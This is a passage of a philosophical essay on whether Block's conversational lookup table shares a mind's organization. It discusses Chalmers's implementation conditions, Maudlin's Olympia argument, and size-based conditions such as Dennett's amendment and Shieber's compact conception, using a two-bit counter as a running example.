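The wheel's state table describes a finite-state automaton, a formal machine with a list of undivided states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, defines what it takes for a physical system to implement such a machine. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton under which every row of the state table holds. For a row with state S and input I, this means that if the system is in any physical state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must cause it to produce an output that maps to the row's output and to enter a physical state that maps to the row's next state.

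The rows have to hold reliably, however the system enters the state. They also have to hold for transitions that never occur on a particular run, so a recording of one run doesn't qualify.

The definition lets many physical states map to one state of the automaton. The two-bit counter implements the wheel's automaton if one maps each pair of values to the number it represents in binary. The lookup table also implements it, up to a point. Its physical states are the 2,047 possible transcripts, including the empty one. One can group them by the number of 1s they contain, keeping only the remainder after division by four:

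| Remainder | Number of transcripts | Value of a in the two-bit counter | Value of b in the two-bit counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 528 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 528 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 496 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 495 | 1 | 1 |

The state table can be checked by starting from any transcript with fewer than ten symbols. If the next input is 0, the new transcript has the same remainder as the old one. If the next input is 1, the remainder goes up by one, or returns to 0 if it was 3. The position in the wheel's table changes in the same way. The entry for the new transcript is 1 exactly when the new remainder is 0, which matches the wheel's output. This reasoning applies whichever transcript one starts from, so all eight rows hold for all 1,023 transcripts that have room for another symbol.

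They fail for the other 1,024, because a full transcript has no next transcript and no next entry. Full transcripts make up more than half of the table's states, and the share would be larger if there were more possible inputs. If the machine could receive any of a thousand symbols, about 999 of every 1,000 transcripts would be full.

Chalmers notices this problem but gives it little weight. Whether a finite tree implements the automaton depends on whether one tolerates failures at the edge, and he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime does any better. The comparison seems fair if it is limited to ten inputs. He adds that it would be troubling enough if an infinite table, which has no edge, were as conscious as a person.

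### The coarsest level that determines behavior

The grouping comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam made in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and it doesn't depend on anything special about counting. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system exposed to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that a system implements the automaton if it has the right input-output dependencies. He concluded that functionalism would imply behaviorism, because having the right functional organization would amount to behaving as if one had it.

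Chalmers rejects Putnam's argument because Putnam matches physical states to formal states only along the run that actually occurs. Nothing ensures that a rock or other system would change correctly if it received different inputs. Chalmers then repairs the argument by adding an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. One can match each of those states to the automaton state that its sequence would lead to. If no sequence reaches some of the automaton's states from the start, a dial that stays wherever someone sets it supplies physical states for them. Any system with an input memory, a dial and the right input-output dependencies implements the automaton. The lookup table's transcript is an input memory, and the table needs no dial because the counter can reach all four states.

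Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive. In his example, one automaton always outputs 0. Another exhaustively calculates whether a number it receives is prime, but it too outputs 0 throughout, whatever the answer. Because the two have the same input-output dispositions, a device that only ever outputs 0 implements the prime-testing automaton if someone attaches a dial and an input memory to it. For the same reason, any two people with the same behavioral dispositions would implement the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial.

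One could reply that the memory in the first device is idle, and that only parts that affect what the system does should count. Chalmers leaves this possibility open but doubts it would work, since the calculation about primes doesn't affect any output either. The reply also wouldn't help with the lookup table, because the table's transcript selects the entry, so changing the transcript usually changes later outputs.

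The problem gets worse because the wheel's four-state automaton is the smallest that can do the job. After zero, one, two or three 1s, the counter needs four, three, two or one more, respectively, before it next outputs 1. A machine that was in the same state in any two of these situations would respond identically from then on, and so make a mistake in at least one of them. Any machine that does the job therefore needs at least four states.

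Every finite-state automaton has a smallest equivalent of this kind. To find it, one first discards states that no inputs could reach and then merges any states that no future sequence of inputs could tell apart. Chalmers takes the result from a textbook by John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman and uses it in an argument that he says Putnam overlooked:

1. Suppose a system implements two automata, each of which is enough to produce its behavior, and the more complex one implements the simpler one. Then the system has its cognitive properties because it implements the simpler one. The additional structure is only a detail of how the simpler one works.
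2. Any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler automaton that has those dependencies too.
3. Therefore, if cognition depends on implementing a finite-state automaton, two systems with the same input-output dispositions have the same cognitive properties.

Chalmers calls premise 1 plausible. The premise extends the reasoning behind his neuron replacements from single neurons to the whole system. Under this premise, the distinction between a and b in the two-bit counter is a detail, because the four-state description accounts for everything the counter does.

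The same construction applies to Bertha for an hour's conversation. Two conditions she could be in would count as the same state of her minimal automaton if she would respond the same way in both, whatever the interrogator went on to type. The automaton therefore only restates her input-output dispositions, and her lookup table implements it as well as she does until the hour runs out. So if any level of description that determines behavior is enough, the organizational reading leads to the same verdict as the dispositional reading.

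Insisting on the level at which a system really works doesn't help unless one can say what singles that level out. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* points out that a physical system implements many computations at once, and none of them is "the" computation it performs. The computer on Chalmers's desk was running a text editor and a clock program, as well as the smaller computations that make these up. Chalmers's solution is to change the kind of description that counts.

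### Describing a system by its parts

Chalmers thinks finite-state automata are the wrong formalism for describing minds because their states have no internal structure. He replaces them with combinatorial state automata, which formalize functional organization. The overall state of such a machine is a list of component states, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has its own rule for changing, which often depends on only a few neighboring components. The two-bit counter is a combinatorial state automaton with the overall state [a, b], and the rules for a' and b' are its component rules.

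A finite combinatorial state automaton can't compute anything that a finite-state automaton can't, because one can always combine its components into a single undivided state, as the wheel does with a and b. Chalmers prefers the combinatorial kind because the conditions for implementing it are stricter. A physical system must have parts that correspond to the components and affect one another as the component rules require.

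An object that nobody designed to meet these demands is very unlikely to do so. An automaton with a thousand components, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states and at least as many transitions. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This refutes John Searle's claim that the wall behind him implements a word processor. It doesn't exclude a lookup table, because an engineer chooses the table's entries to produce the right transitions.

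If one can define the parts however one likes, the lookup table also implements the two-bit counter's component rules. Let "a is 1" mean that the transcript is one of the 1,023 that contain an odd number of 1s. Let "b is 1" mean that it is one of the 991 whose number of 1s leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4. A new 1 changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the rule for a holds. It changes b exactly when a is 1, because the remainder then goes from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 0, so the rule for b holds too. Until the tenth input, every transition of the two-bit counter has a counterpart in the table. Chalmers proves more generally that, without some restriction on parts, any system that implements the collapsed automaton also implements the combinatorial one.

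His restriction is that the components must be independent in a strong sense. The simplest way to ensure this is to require that each component correspond to a distinct physical region, and that the physical differences between its possible states all lie within that region. In the two-bit counter, a could be one switch and b another. In the lookup table, whether a is 1 and whether b is 1 both depend on all the filled cells of the transcript. No part of the machine is the location of b and not of a, so the table doesn't implement the two-bit counter's automaton.

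The wheel fails for the same reason. We can let "b is 1" mean that the wheel is in position 2 or 3, but the wheel also carries a, and no part of it carries only a or only b. The restriction therefore excludes an ordinary mechanism as well as the lookup table. It also breaks the argument from minimal machines for anyone who thinks the division into parts matters. Two systems can still share an automaton, but sharing it no longer guarantees that they are alike.

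Switching formalisms doesn't by itself solve the problem of levels, however. Chalmers notes that one can describe any finite-state automaton as a combinatorial one, and the obvious way is to give it a single component. That description also determines behavior, and Bertha and her table both satisfy it for an hour. To exclude the table, Chalmers's principle has to require a match at a level where the system has several interacting parts. For the brain, he uses the level of neurons, which is certainly fine enough. But a reason for choosing that level has to come from how the brain produces behavior, since a description that doesn't divide the system into parts fits the behavior equally well.

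### Flipping one digit

The difference between having a part and merely having a group of states to name after it shows up under an intervention, which sets one part of a system to a chosen state from outside. Give all three machines the inputs 1, 1. The two-bit counter now has a = 0 and b = 1, the wheel is in position 2, and the lookup table's transcript reads 1, 1. Reach into the two-bit counter and flip b to 0, without touching a. If the next input is 0, the counter outputs 1, whereas it would have output 0 if left alone. If the next inputs are all 1s, the outputs are as follows:

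| After inputs 1, 1 | First further 1 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b left alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b flipped to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lookup table with one transcript symbol changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The flip makes the counter behave as if it had received no 1s, and the effect lasts as long as the counter runs. Since a is unchanged, the next two 1s flip a as they would have anyway, and the second also flips b, because a is then 1. All later states follow from applying the two rules to the altered pair of values.

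One could change two kinds of stored symbol in the lookup table, those in the transcript and those in the entries. Changing one symbol in the transcript 1, 1 leaves a single 1, which corresponds to changing both a and b in the two-bit counter. Changing both symbols, so that the transcript reads 0, 0, reproduces the effect of flipping b alone. But changing both symbols doesn't work after some other inputs, such as 1, 0. The two-bit counter then has a = 1 and b = 0, and flipping b makes it behave as if it had received three 1s, which a transcript of two symbols can't contain. One could add a third symbol to the transcript, but the machine would then run out of entries one input sooner.

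Changing a stored entry does even less. If one changes the entry for the sequence 1, 1, 0 from 0 to 1, the machine gives a different output when that sequence occurs, but every other output stays the same because the machine doesn't use that entry again. To imitate the flip of b for the rest of the run, one would have to change 255 of the 510 entries that begin with 1, 1, namely those that continue with an even number of further 1s. Even these changes would have no effect if the run had begun with 0, 1. In the two-bit counter, the same switch holds the value of b after every history.

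A half turn of the wheel always has the same effect as flipping b and leaving a alone, because it swaps position 0 with 2 and position 1 with 3. An experimenter who could see only the outputs couldn't tell whether someone had flipped the switch for b in the two-bit counter or given the wheel a half turn. But if the switch for b jams at 0, the two-bit counter keeps working with a alone and outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s is even. The wheel has no separate part for b that could jam in this way.

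### Where the requirement is too weak and too strict

Besides requiring distinct parts, we must require the component rules to hold for every combination of the parts' states, including combinations that no sequence of inputs would produce. Suppose the lookup table keeps two transcripts in separate regions and writes every input into both. The first transcript determines a and the second determines b. As long as nobody interferes, both values follow the rules. Now suppose the machine receives a single 1, and someone then changes the first transcript to read 0, so that a = 0 and b = 0. When another 1 arrives, b should stay 0, because a is 0. But the second transcript now reads 1, 1, which makes b = 1. The change to a had no effect on b because nothing connects the two regions.

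Chalmers considers this kind of system and rejects it for the same reason. A system can avoid the mistake only if every part is sensitive to the previous state of every other part. He then describes a system that has this sensitivity but only keeps records. Whenever an input arrives, each part replaces its contents with a copy of the old contents of all the parts, followed by the input.

In a version of this system for the counter, each of two regions starts with one symbol. Each contains three symbols after one input, seven after two, and 2,047 after ten. After every input, each region holds a complete record of what both regions contained before it, whether or not someone interfered, so one can map its contents to whatever value of a or b the rules require. If an experimenter replaces the contents of one region, both regions copy the replacement at the next step, and the values are still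 correct. The system has separate parts that one can vary independently, and all the rules hold.

Chalmers doesn't think such a system should count as an implementation. He suggests requiring either that the same causal mechanism underlie all the instances of a transition, rather than an enormous collection of unrelated cases, or that the states in question be causally relevant. He admits that he doesn't know how to state either requirement precisely. In the meantime, he argues that no system that could physically exist is a false implementation of this kind, because it would have to be too large. A system with three components would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. One with as many components as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

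This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, who claimed that ordinary objects like rocks and walls implement every computation. It works less well against Block, because his lookup table couldn't physically exist either. A defender of the table could replace its transcript with these growing records and say that it now has the required parts. Chalmers could reply that his principle holds only by natural necessity, but that reply would also apply to the original lookup table, so he wouldn't need the requirement of distinct parts to deal with it.

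The requirement may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to keep track of it. A two-bit counter running on such a computer might keep b in different places at different times, so no fixed region would correspond to b. Chalmers would like to count such systems as implementing the counter. One of his suggestions is that the computer implements a more complex automaton, whose components include the pointers, and that this automaton stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler one. But the lookup table's transcript also stands in a mathematical relation to b, since b is the twos digit of the number of 1s in it. A suitable relation would therefore have to allow a pointer to one memory cell and exclude a count over the entire transcript.

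Machines with distinct, fixed parts can still divide the same work differently. Engineers sometimes build a counter from two binary parts, p and q, connected in a ring. When a 1 arrives, p takes the old value of q, and q takes the opposite of the old value of p. When a 0 arrives, nothing changes. From p = 0 and q = 0, successive 1s take the pair through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), then back to (0, 0). If the machine outputs 1 whenever it is in (0, 0), it is another behavioral twin of the two-bit counter. But after the inputs 1, 1 it is in (1, 1), where flipping p makes it behave as if it had received one 1, and flipping q as if it had received three, so neither flip has the effect of flipping b.

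So the ring counter isn't an isomorph of the two-bit counter at the level of their two parts, though it has as much internal organization. If minds differed in this way, two of them might share every disposition without being isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, like Block's Martians and us. His principle wouldn't settle whether they had the same experiences, just as it doesn't settle the question for the lookup table on the organizational reading.

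### Indexing by state and indexing by history

Any digital machine with finitely many states has a state table, and one can write the two-bit counter's with the same eight rows as the wheel's. A machine built from tables can still have the counter's organization. The part that holds b could use a list of eight rows, one for each combination of a, b and x, and the part that holds a could use a list of four. As long as each lookup depends on the current states of the parts, the machine is organized like the two-bit counter, and flipping b has the same effects as before.

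The lookup table is distinctive because it finds its entries by the whole transcript so far. The wheel's table has a row for each current position, so the wheel reuses the same rows whenever it returns to a position. After four 1s it is back where it started, with no record of those inputs. The lookup table never returns to an earlier state. The transcripts 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0 lead to the same outputs from then on only because the engineer copied the same pattern of outputs into two different regions of the list. In the wheel, a single position is responsible for the outputs in both cases.

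The lookup table has this feature together with the absence of parts corresponding to a and b, but the two can come apart. The wheel has no such parts and isn't indexed by history. The system of swelling records has the parts but keeps a state for every history:

| | Separate parts for a and b | No separate parts for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| States recur | Two-bit counter | Wheel |
| New state for every history | Swelling records | Lookup table |

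Someone who wants to exclude the lookup table therefore has to decide which feature disqualifies it. The choice determines whether they must also exclude a possible machine that resembles the wheel but has Bertha's dispositions. This machine would hold her entire condition in one undivided state and use a state table with a row for every pair of condition and input. The table would be enormous, since even three hundred two-valued parts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ overall states. But it wouldn't run out of entries after an hour, and its states could recur. Changing its memory of a nephew's name would require moving the whole machine to a different state. The machine has no mind if a mind requires separate parts, but it isn't excluded if the only objection to Block's machine is that it indexes its replies by history.

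## Counterfactual inputs and counterfactual internal states

Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation mostly concern situations that never occur. The rows of a state table have to hold for inputs that nobody supplies, and the rules for separate parts have to hold for combinations of states that no input would produce. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Whether a device that talks like Bertha counts as sharing her organization depends on which counterfactuals have to be true of it.

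Suppose someone records Bertha's side of one conversation, including the pauses, and plays it back to a new interrogator who happens to type exactly what the first one typed. When he types "Explain general relativity," the recording prints her suggestion that he ask her nephew, the professor. The exchange makes sense, but the recording would have printed the same suggestion if he had typed "Do you like fish?" Bertha's lookup table would have answered either message as she would.

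Now suppose someone changes one of Bertha's memories instead of the conversation, so that she believes her nephew is a plumber. She would stop recommending him as an authority on physics. She would also reply differently if the interrogator mentioned a leaking tap or asked which of her relatives had been to university. These changes are effects of her internal dispositions, which are the ways one part of a system would change if another part were in a different state. The table has no part that holds what Bertha believes about her nephew. An engineer could rewrite the reply about relativity, but the table's replies in every other conversation would still be consistent with his being a professor.

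| | Recording | Lookup table | Bertha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs for the inputs that occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right outputs for all other inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right changes if an internal part were in a different state | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, "right" means "as Bertha's own parts would change". The lookup table does react to interference in a regular way. If someone rewrote its transcript, it would continue as Bertha would after the rewritten conversation. But no transcript corresponds to Bertha having a false memory that didn't come from anything said in the conversation.

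Programmers could turn the recording into the table by adding Bertha's replies to other possible messages, one at a time, until they had covered everything an interrogator could type in an hour. Each addition makes the outputs right for more inputs, but none gives the machine a part that functions as her memory of her nephew does.

Many philosophers nonetheless require only correct responses to counterfactual inputs. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, explains the worry that without such a requirement, rocks and pails of water would count as performing computations, perhaps even computations sufficient for a mind. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls the requirement counterfactual sensitivity and defines it as a system's ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs. The recording lacks this ability, but the lookup table has it because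 its programmers wrote a reply for every input. The article adds that a system is fully sensitive only if all its components can operate as designed on any valid input. The table meets this condition too, since its searching device works on any transcript and each stored reply only has to be retrieved when needed. To exclude the table, the requirement would have to mention the design of the person the table imitates.

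### Maudlin's lazy machine

A more basic objection is that what would have happened can't matter to what a system experiences now. A toothache at 12:05 is an event that seems to depend on what is going on in the sufferer at that time, which doesn't include things that didn't happen.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turns this thought into an argument against computational theories of consciousness, according to which a system is conscious because it runs a suitable program. He argues that three claims are inconsistent:

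- Sufficiency: for each type of experience, there is a program and a tape such that any machine running that program on that tape, through the right sequence of states, has the experience while it does so.
- Necessity: a system has an experience only if one can describe it as performing some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

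The tape belongs to a Turing machine, a formal machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time. The machine's current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. In support of supervenience, Maudlin points out that stimulating certain areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time of the stimulation. He relies only on a modest consequence of the thesis, that putting an inert object near a system, with no causal connection to it, can't create or destroy an experience.

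Maudlin asks how little a machine can do while still running the program, or in his words, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He rules out trivial answers, such as a rock whose two "states" are sitting on a table for one minute and sitting there for the next. His argument doesn't rely on the oddity of conscious machines made of strange materials. He finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes could cause a toothache, but no more incomprehensible than how impulses along neurons do.

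Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs the program for, say, a toothache. Its material doesn't matter, and he imagines clockwork that might have to be as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin rearranges them in the order Klara visits them during this one run. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a duplicate at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same digit. Klara now works from left to right.

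After this rearrangement, an arm with a much simpler mechanism can do Klara's work. It travels along the row, filling some troughs with a hose and emptying others by striking a rod attached to the plug. It replays Klara's run, making the same changes in the same order without reading anything, so it would carry on even if a trough that should be full were empty. The necessity claim implies that the arm has no toothache, because it isn't processing any information.

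Maudlin then restores the counterfactuals. At each trough he installs a float, latched at the water level expected when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. Each trough also has its own copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would be in at that step and held still by a block of wood between its gears. A chain joins the block to the float. If the water isn't at the expected level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops. One more copy waits at the end to continue after the arm has finished. Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

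Olympia counts as being in a given state of the program if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough that Klara would visit in that state. Olympia therefore goes through the right states and makes the right transitions between them whatever the troughs contain, so it runs the program. The sufficiency claim then implies that Olympia has a toothache when the run goes as expected. But on that run the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack, and no gear turns in any copy of Klara. Apart from the opening of latches, all the activity is the arm's. Olympia therefore has a toothache only when the idle machinery is attached, even though the same things happen without it, which contradicts supervenience.

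A computationalist might suspect that removing so much clockwork changes the activity. Maudlin answers with smaller changes. He hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out a block, the gears would jam against the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Or he lets the chains rust until, on some run, they would break instead of pulling the blocks out. The computationalist would have to say that the toothache stops on that run, though nothing moves any differently. Maudlin also considers removing the pins that the ball never comes near in a pinball machine. The ball takes the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way, even though a different push would now send the ball somewhere new.

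The same point applies to brains. Suppose two recordings of every neuron in a person's brain match exactly, but between them someone cut a connection that played no part in the activity either time. Maudlin says a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only during the first recording. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about the brain and experience.

### What the objection does to the ordering

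Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance doesn't include Maudlin's necessity claim or imply that a patient's experience changes when a cut connection alters the organization. Chalmers can therefore say that the patient feels just the same. Olympia is a harder case for him. If Olympia shares Klara's organization and experience depends only on activity, the bare arm, which is only a recording, has Klara's toothache too.

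He could deny that Olympia shares Klara's organization. The arm's position represents Klara's whole state at once. If that state has several parts that can vary separately, nothing in the arm corresponds to any one of them, and Olympia fails for the same reason as the wheel. This is a good reply to Olympia as Maudlin describes it, but a critic could redesign Olympia with separate parts.

Maudlin discusses Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, in which someone cuts the connections between neurons and gives each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it whenever the others would have. Every neuron fires as before. Maudlin observes that a computationalist can dismiss this brain because the right counterfactuals are false of it. If neuron A had stayed silent, neuron B would have fired anyway. But a critic can add idle machinery here too, by fitting each neuron with a device that would reconnect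 it to its old neighbors if any of them departed from the schedule. The brain would then respond correctly to different inputs and to changes in its own neurons, though the connections would do nothing as long as the neurons kept to the schedule. So requiring the right internal dispositions excludes the lookup table but does not answer Maudlin's objection.

The objection also applies to anyone who credits the table with experiences because it has Bertha's input-output dispositions. A conversation of fifty exchanges uses only fifty of the replies stored in Block's tree. If someone erases a reply on a branch that the interrogator never reaches, the table no longer has all of Bertha's dispositions, but everything it does in this conversation stays the same.

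Block's conclusion is about intelligence, where the objection has less force. Maudlin concedes that intelligence seems more dispositional than a tickle or an itch, so counterfactuals could reasonably matter to it. But he argues that people exercise intelligence in particular acts. He imagines an Olympia that solves a problem, and finds it implausible that moving the metal pieces a few centimeters could turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one. This case is less troubling than the toothache, because calling a solution intelligent usually involves some claim about how its author would have handled a slightly different problem.

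### One run of a rock

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion from Putnam's argument about rocks. Chalmers had objected that Putnam matches a rock to an automaton only along the run that actually occurs. Bishop accepts this limit and defends the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system (one exposed to its surroundings) implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. The trace is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on that run.

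Suppose an automaton with its input fixed in advance goes through the states A, B, A, C. As Chalmers explains, Putnam held that radiation from a natural clock reaches ordinary objects such as rocks, so their total physical state keeps changing without ever repeating. We can then count the first and third of four successive states of a rock as A, the second as B and the fourth as C, and the rock has gone through the same sequence. If going through the sequence were enough for an experience, the rock would have that experience. Bishop concludes that nobody can explain feelings and visual experiences functionally.

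A functionalist will reply that the trace isn't enough, so the argument depends on Bishop's claim that counterfactuals cannot count. One can defend this claim with a series of small changes, much like Chalmers's neuron replacements. We begin with a robot whose program covers every input and fix what it will see and hear for the next hour. We then delete, one at a time, the branches of the program that won't run in that hour, until only the trace is left. The robot does the same things at every stage, so if its experience fades along the way, it fades because we deleted code that would not have run anyway.

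Chalmers can reply that his own series preserves the organization at each step and this one doesn't, but that reply requires him to give up supervenience in Maudlin's sense. The deletions also weaken his case against fading. Fading seemed implausible because the spectator at the basketball game would be a rational man who was wrong about his own experience. A robot that would call the uniforms red whatever color they were isn't clearly judging anything, so there may be no one who is mistaken.

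Maudlin's argument doesn't need Bishop's claim about open systems. Colin Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes suitable counterfactual requirements do stop rocks from implementing every computation. Maudlin objects to what those requirements imply.

### Barnes and Klein

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that Olympia doesn't compute at all, because a machine computes something from an input only if that input is an active cause of its activity. On the expected run, the water levels don't cause the arm to do anything, since it would move the same way over any troughs. If Barnes is right, Olympia is no counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because it doesn't run the program.

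His condition excludes the recording for the same reason, but it doesn't exclude the lookup table, because the interrogator's sentences cause the table's search to end at a particular reply. It also seems possible to redesign Olympia to meet the condition. Each float could start halfway, so that the water has to push it up or down. At the expected level the float would press a switch that sends the arm on, and at the other level it would pull the chain. The water would then help to cause every step, while the copies of Klara would still be idle. The arm would have become a lookup table with one stored run. Even without the copies, it would compute whether the input matches its list, so a computationalist would have to explain why that computation is too trivial to be enough for a toothache.

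Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, changes the account of computation instead. Dispositions seem to have a basis in how a thing is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase that is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, which it has whether or not anyone drops it. On Klein's account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, meaning the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. A piece of metal hanging in a stopped machine nearby makes no difference to those changes. A system can therefore run a program on some possible inputs and not on others, and it can be computing now even if it would fail on an input that never arrives.

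Bartlett argues that this attempt to save computational theories fails. Klein at least has to explain why the bare arm doesn't count as running Klara's program on one input, because if it does, a recording can have a toothache. The explanation has to be that the arm's moving parts lack some disposition that Klara's have, and that disposition will concern what the parts would do in other circumstances. This may be acceptable, since the disposition would belong to parts that are active during the run.

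Whether Klein's reply also helps the lookup table depends on which dispositions count. The unread entries are already on the tape, as real as the atoms of the vase, and they are why the table would answer a question about fish correctly. If everything present in the machine counts, the table has a present basis for all of Bertha's input-output dispositions. But this reading doesn't answer Maudlin, who objects that the copies of Klara and the pieces of metal do nothing during the run, even though they are present too.

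Klein says that computation doesn't require extraneous structure, which suggests that only the dispositions of the working parts count. If so, the table's unread entries don't count. During a conversation, its working parts are the transcript, the searching device and the replies it prints. The searching device would treat any transcript in the same way, but what it found would depend on entries that are idle now. Each printed reply is useful at only one point in one line of conversation. In Bertha, one active part can shape many different replies. The memory that makes her recommend her nephew would also have shaped her answer about the leaking tap.

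Maudlin reaches a similar requirement. If a mind has to run a certain kind of program, as he allows it may, then the system's physical activity must directly support the counterfactual relations that make up the program. He compares Olympia to a film, with each stopped copy of Klara as a still frame and the arm as the projector's light. The lookup table fails his requirement because almost everything it would have said in reply to other inputs depends on idle entries.

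It is hard to identify the working parts. A part can work without moving. When the two-bit counter receives a 0, both its switches stay where they are, yet the output depends on their positions. A part also doesn't count as working just because changing it would have changed the output. In Olympia, a different water level would have changed the results through a chain that did nothing on the actual run. Maudlin uses the chains to show that information can pass between two points without any physical process connecting them. An intact slack chain carries information about the trough and a rusted one doesn't, although nothing happens in either.

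Klein's later paper *Olympia and Other O-Machines* identifies a machine's basic operations with the places where one can intervene on it. He classes devices that only reproduce a preset series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which can obtain an answer from an "oracle" in a single step, without working it out. Klein accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it has the architecture of an ordinary Turing machine, even though it would behave like one on other inputs.

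The lookup table seems to belong in the same class. Fetching a stored reply is one of its basic operations, and an experimenter can change which reply it fetches or what the reply contains. But no operation between the input and the reply consults a belief about a nephew, so the experimenter cannot intervene on such a belief.

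## Size, speed and compression as conditions

The lookup table is also vastly larger than Bertha, a difference anyone can notice without a theory of working parts. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is the difference that matters. On their view, a system with a mind has to produce its behavior without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

### How fast the table grows

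Suppose a machine can receive any of k inputs at each step and has to run for T steps. A lookup table needs an entry for every sequence of one to T inputs, which makes

k + k² + … + kᵀ entries.

If k is large, nearly all of these come from the last term, so the table has about kᵀ entries, and each further step multiplies its size by about k. That is exponential growth. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of T, such as T², sets a limit on it. For the counter that outputs 1 when the number of 1s is divisible by four, k is 2:

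| Steps | Entries in the lookup table | Rows in the wheel's state table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 8 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 8 |
| 100 | About 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 8 |

The lookup table is large because it stores outputs for all the histories that never occur, not because it remembers the past. A counter that kept a transcript and recounted the 1s in it at every step would also enter a new state after every history, but it would need only T cells for the transcript.

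In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version of Block's machine whose size depends on whether parts of its table can be reused. A computer replaces someone's brain and controls the body with an Excel workbook. Each sheet lists the possible states of the body's sense organs and gives, for each state, a motor command and the number of the sheet to open next. If the computer never opens the same sheet twice, the workbook is a tree and grows exponentially with the length of the robot's life. If sheets can recur, the workbook is a state table, and a longer life doesn't require a larger one. Pelczar sets no time limit, and without one a finite workbook eventually has to reuse its sheets. A condition against exponential growth would exclude the tree but not the state table, even though the computer does the same thing at each step with both.

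### Dennett's amendment

At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett urged Block to add a condition to the definition of conversational intelligence, requiring the system to avoid exponential growth in its search. The condition fits a view common in artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, thought that the job of intelligence was to prevent an "exponential explosion of search". If each extra move that a chess program looked ahead multiplied its work by ten, looking six moves further would take a million times as long.

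Block's first reply, that anyone who adds a condition on internal processing concedes psychologism, seems right. This is especially awkward for Dennett, who accepts the label "superficialist" in *Get Real* (1994). He argues there that a conscious being and a zombie that acts just as if it were conscious are equivalent, because nobody can distinguish them. Nobody could distinguish Bertha from her table by talking to them either. But Dennett also denies that the skin is an important boundary, and he allows events inside the head as evidence for interpreting someone. He can therefore say that opening the machine would reveal the difference. This makes his position consistent, but it requires him to count internal processing as a kind of behavior.

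Block also argues that "averts" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system only postpones the explosion, using methods that would eventually explode but handling tasks short enough for the available resources. The table, or a smaller variant of it, might then qualify. It could also mean that a system avoids explosive methods altogether. In that case people might not qualify, because human minds, like many AI programs, may rely on methods that work only because the problems are short.

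Another difficulty is that a single machine doesn't have a growth rate. Block's table for an hour's conversation has a fixed size, and only a series of tables for longer and longer conversations grows. Complexity theory usually deals with such series. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, raises this problem in a note, where he doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrary lengths when human conversational capacity is finite. A condition that applies to Bertha therefore has to compare the size of one system with the length of one conversation.

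### How long a conversation would exhaust the universe

Shieber (2007) formulates such a condition in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Under what he calls the compact conception of intelligence, an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli without storage exponential in the length of the sequence. Block had complained that Dennett's amendment was ad hoc, since someone might always find another counterexample that required another amendment. Shieber answers that his condition amounts to requiring that the agent hasn't memorized its replies, and that memorization is what makes the table seem unintelligent.

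Shieber then restates the condition as a minimum length for the test. The agent has to handle sequences at least as long as the logarithm of its storage capacity. A conversation that carries b bits of information is one of roughly 2ᵇ possibilities, so a machine with M bits of storage can't hold a reply for each one once b exceeds log₂ M. If M has an upper limit, no memorizing machine can pass a test beyond a certain length.

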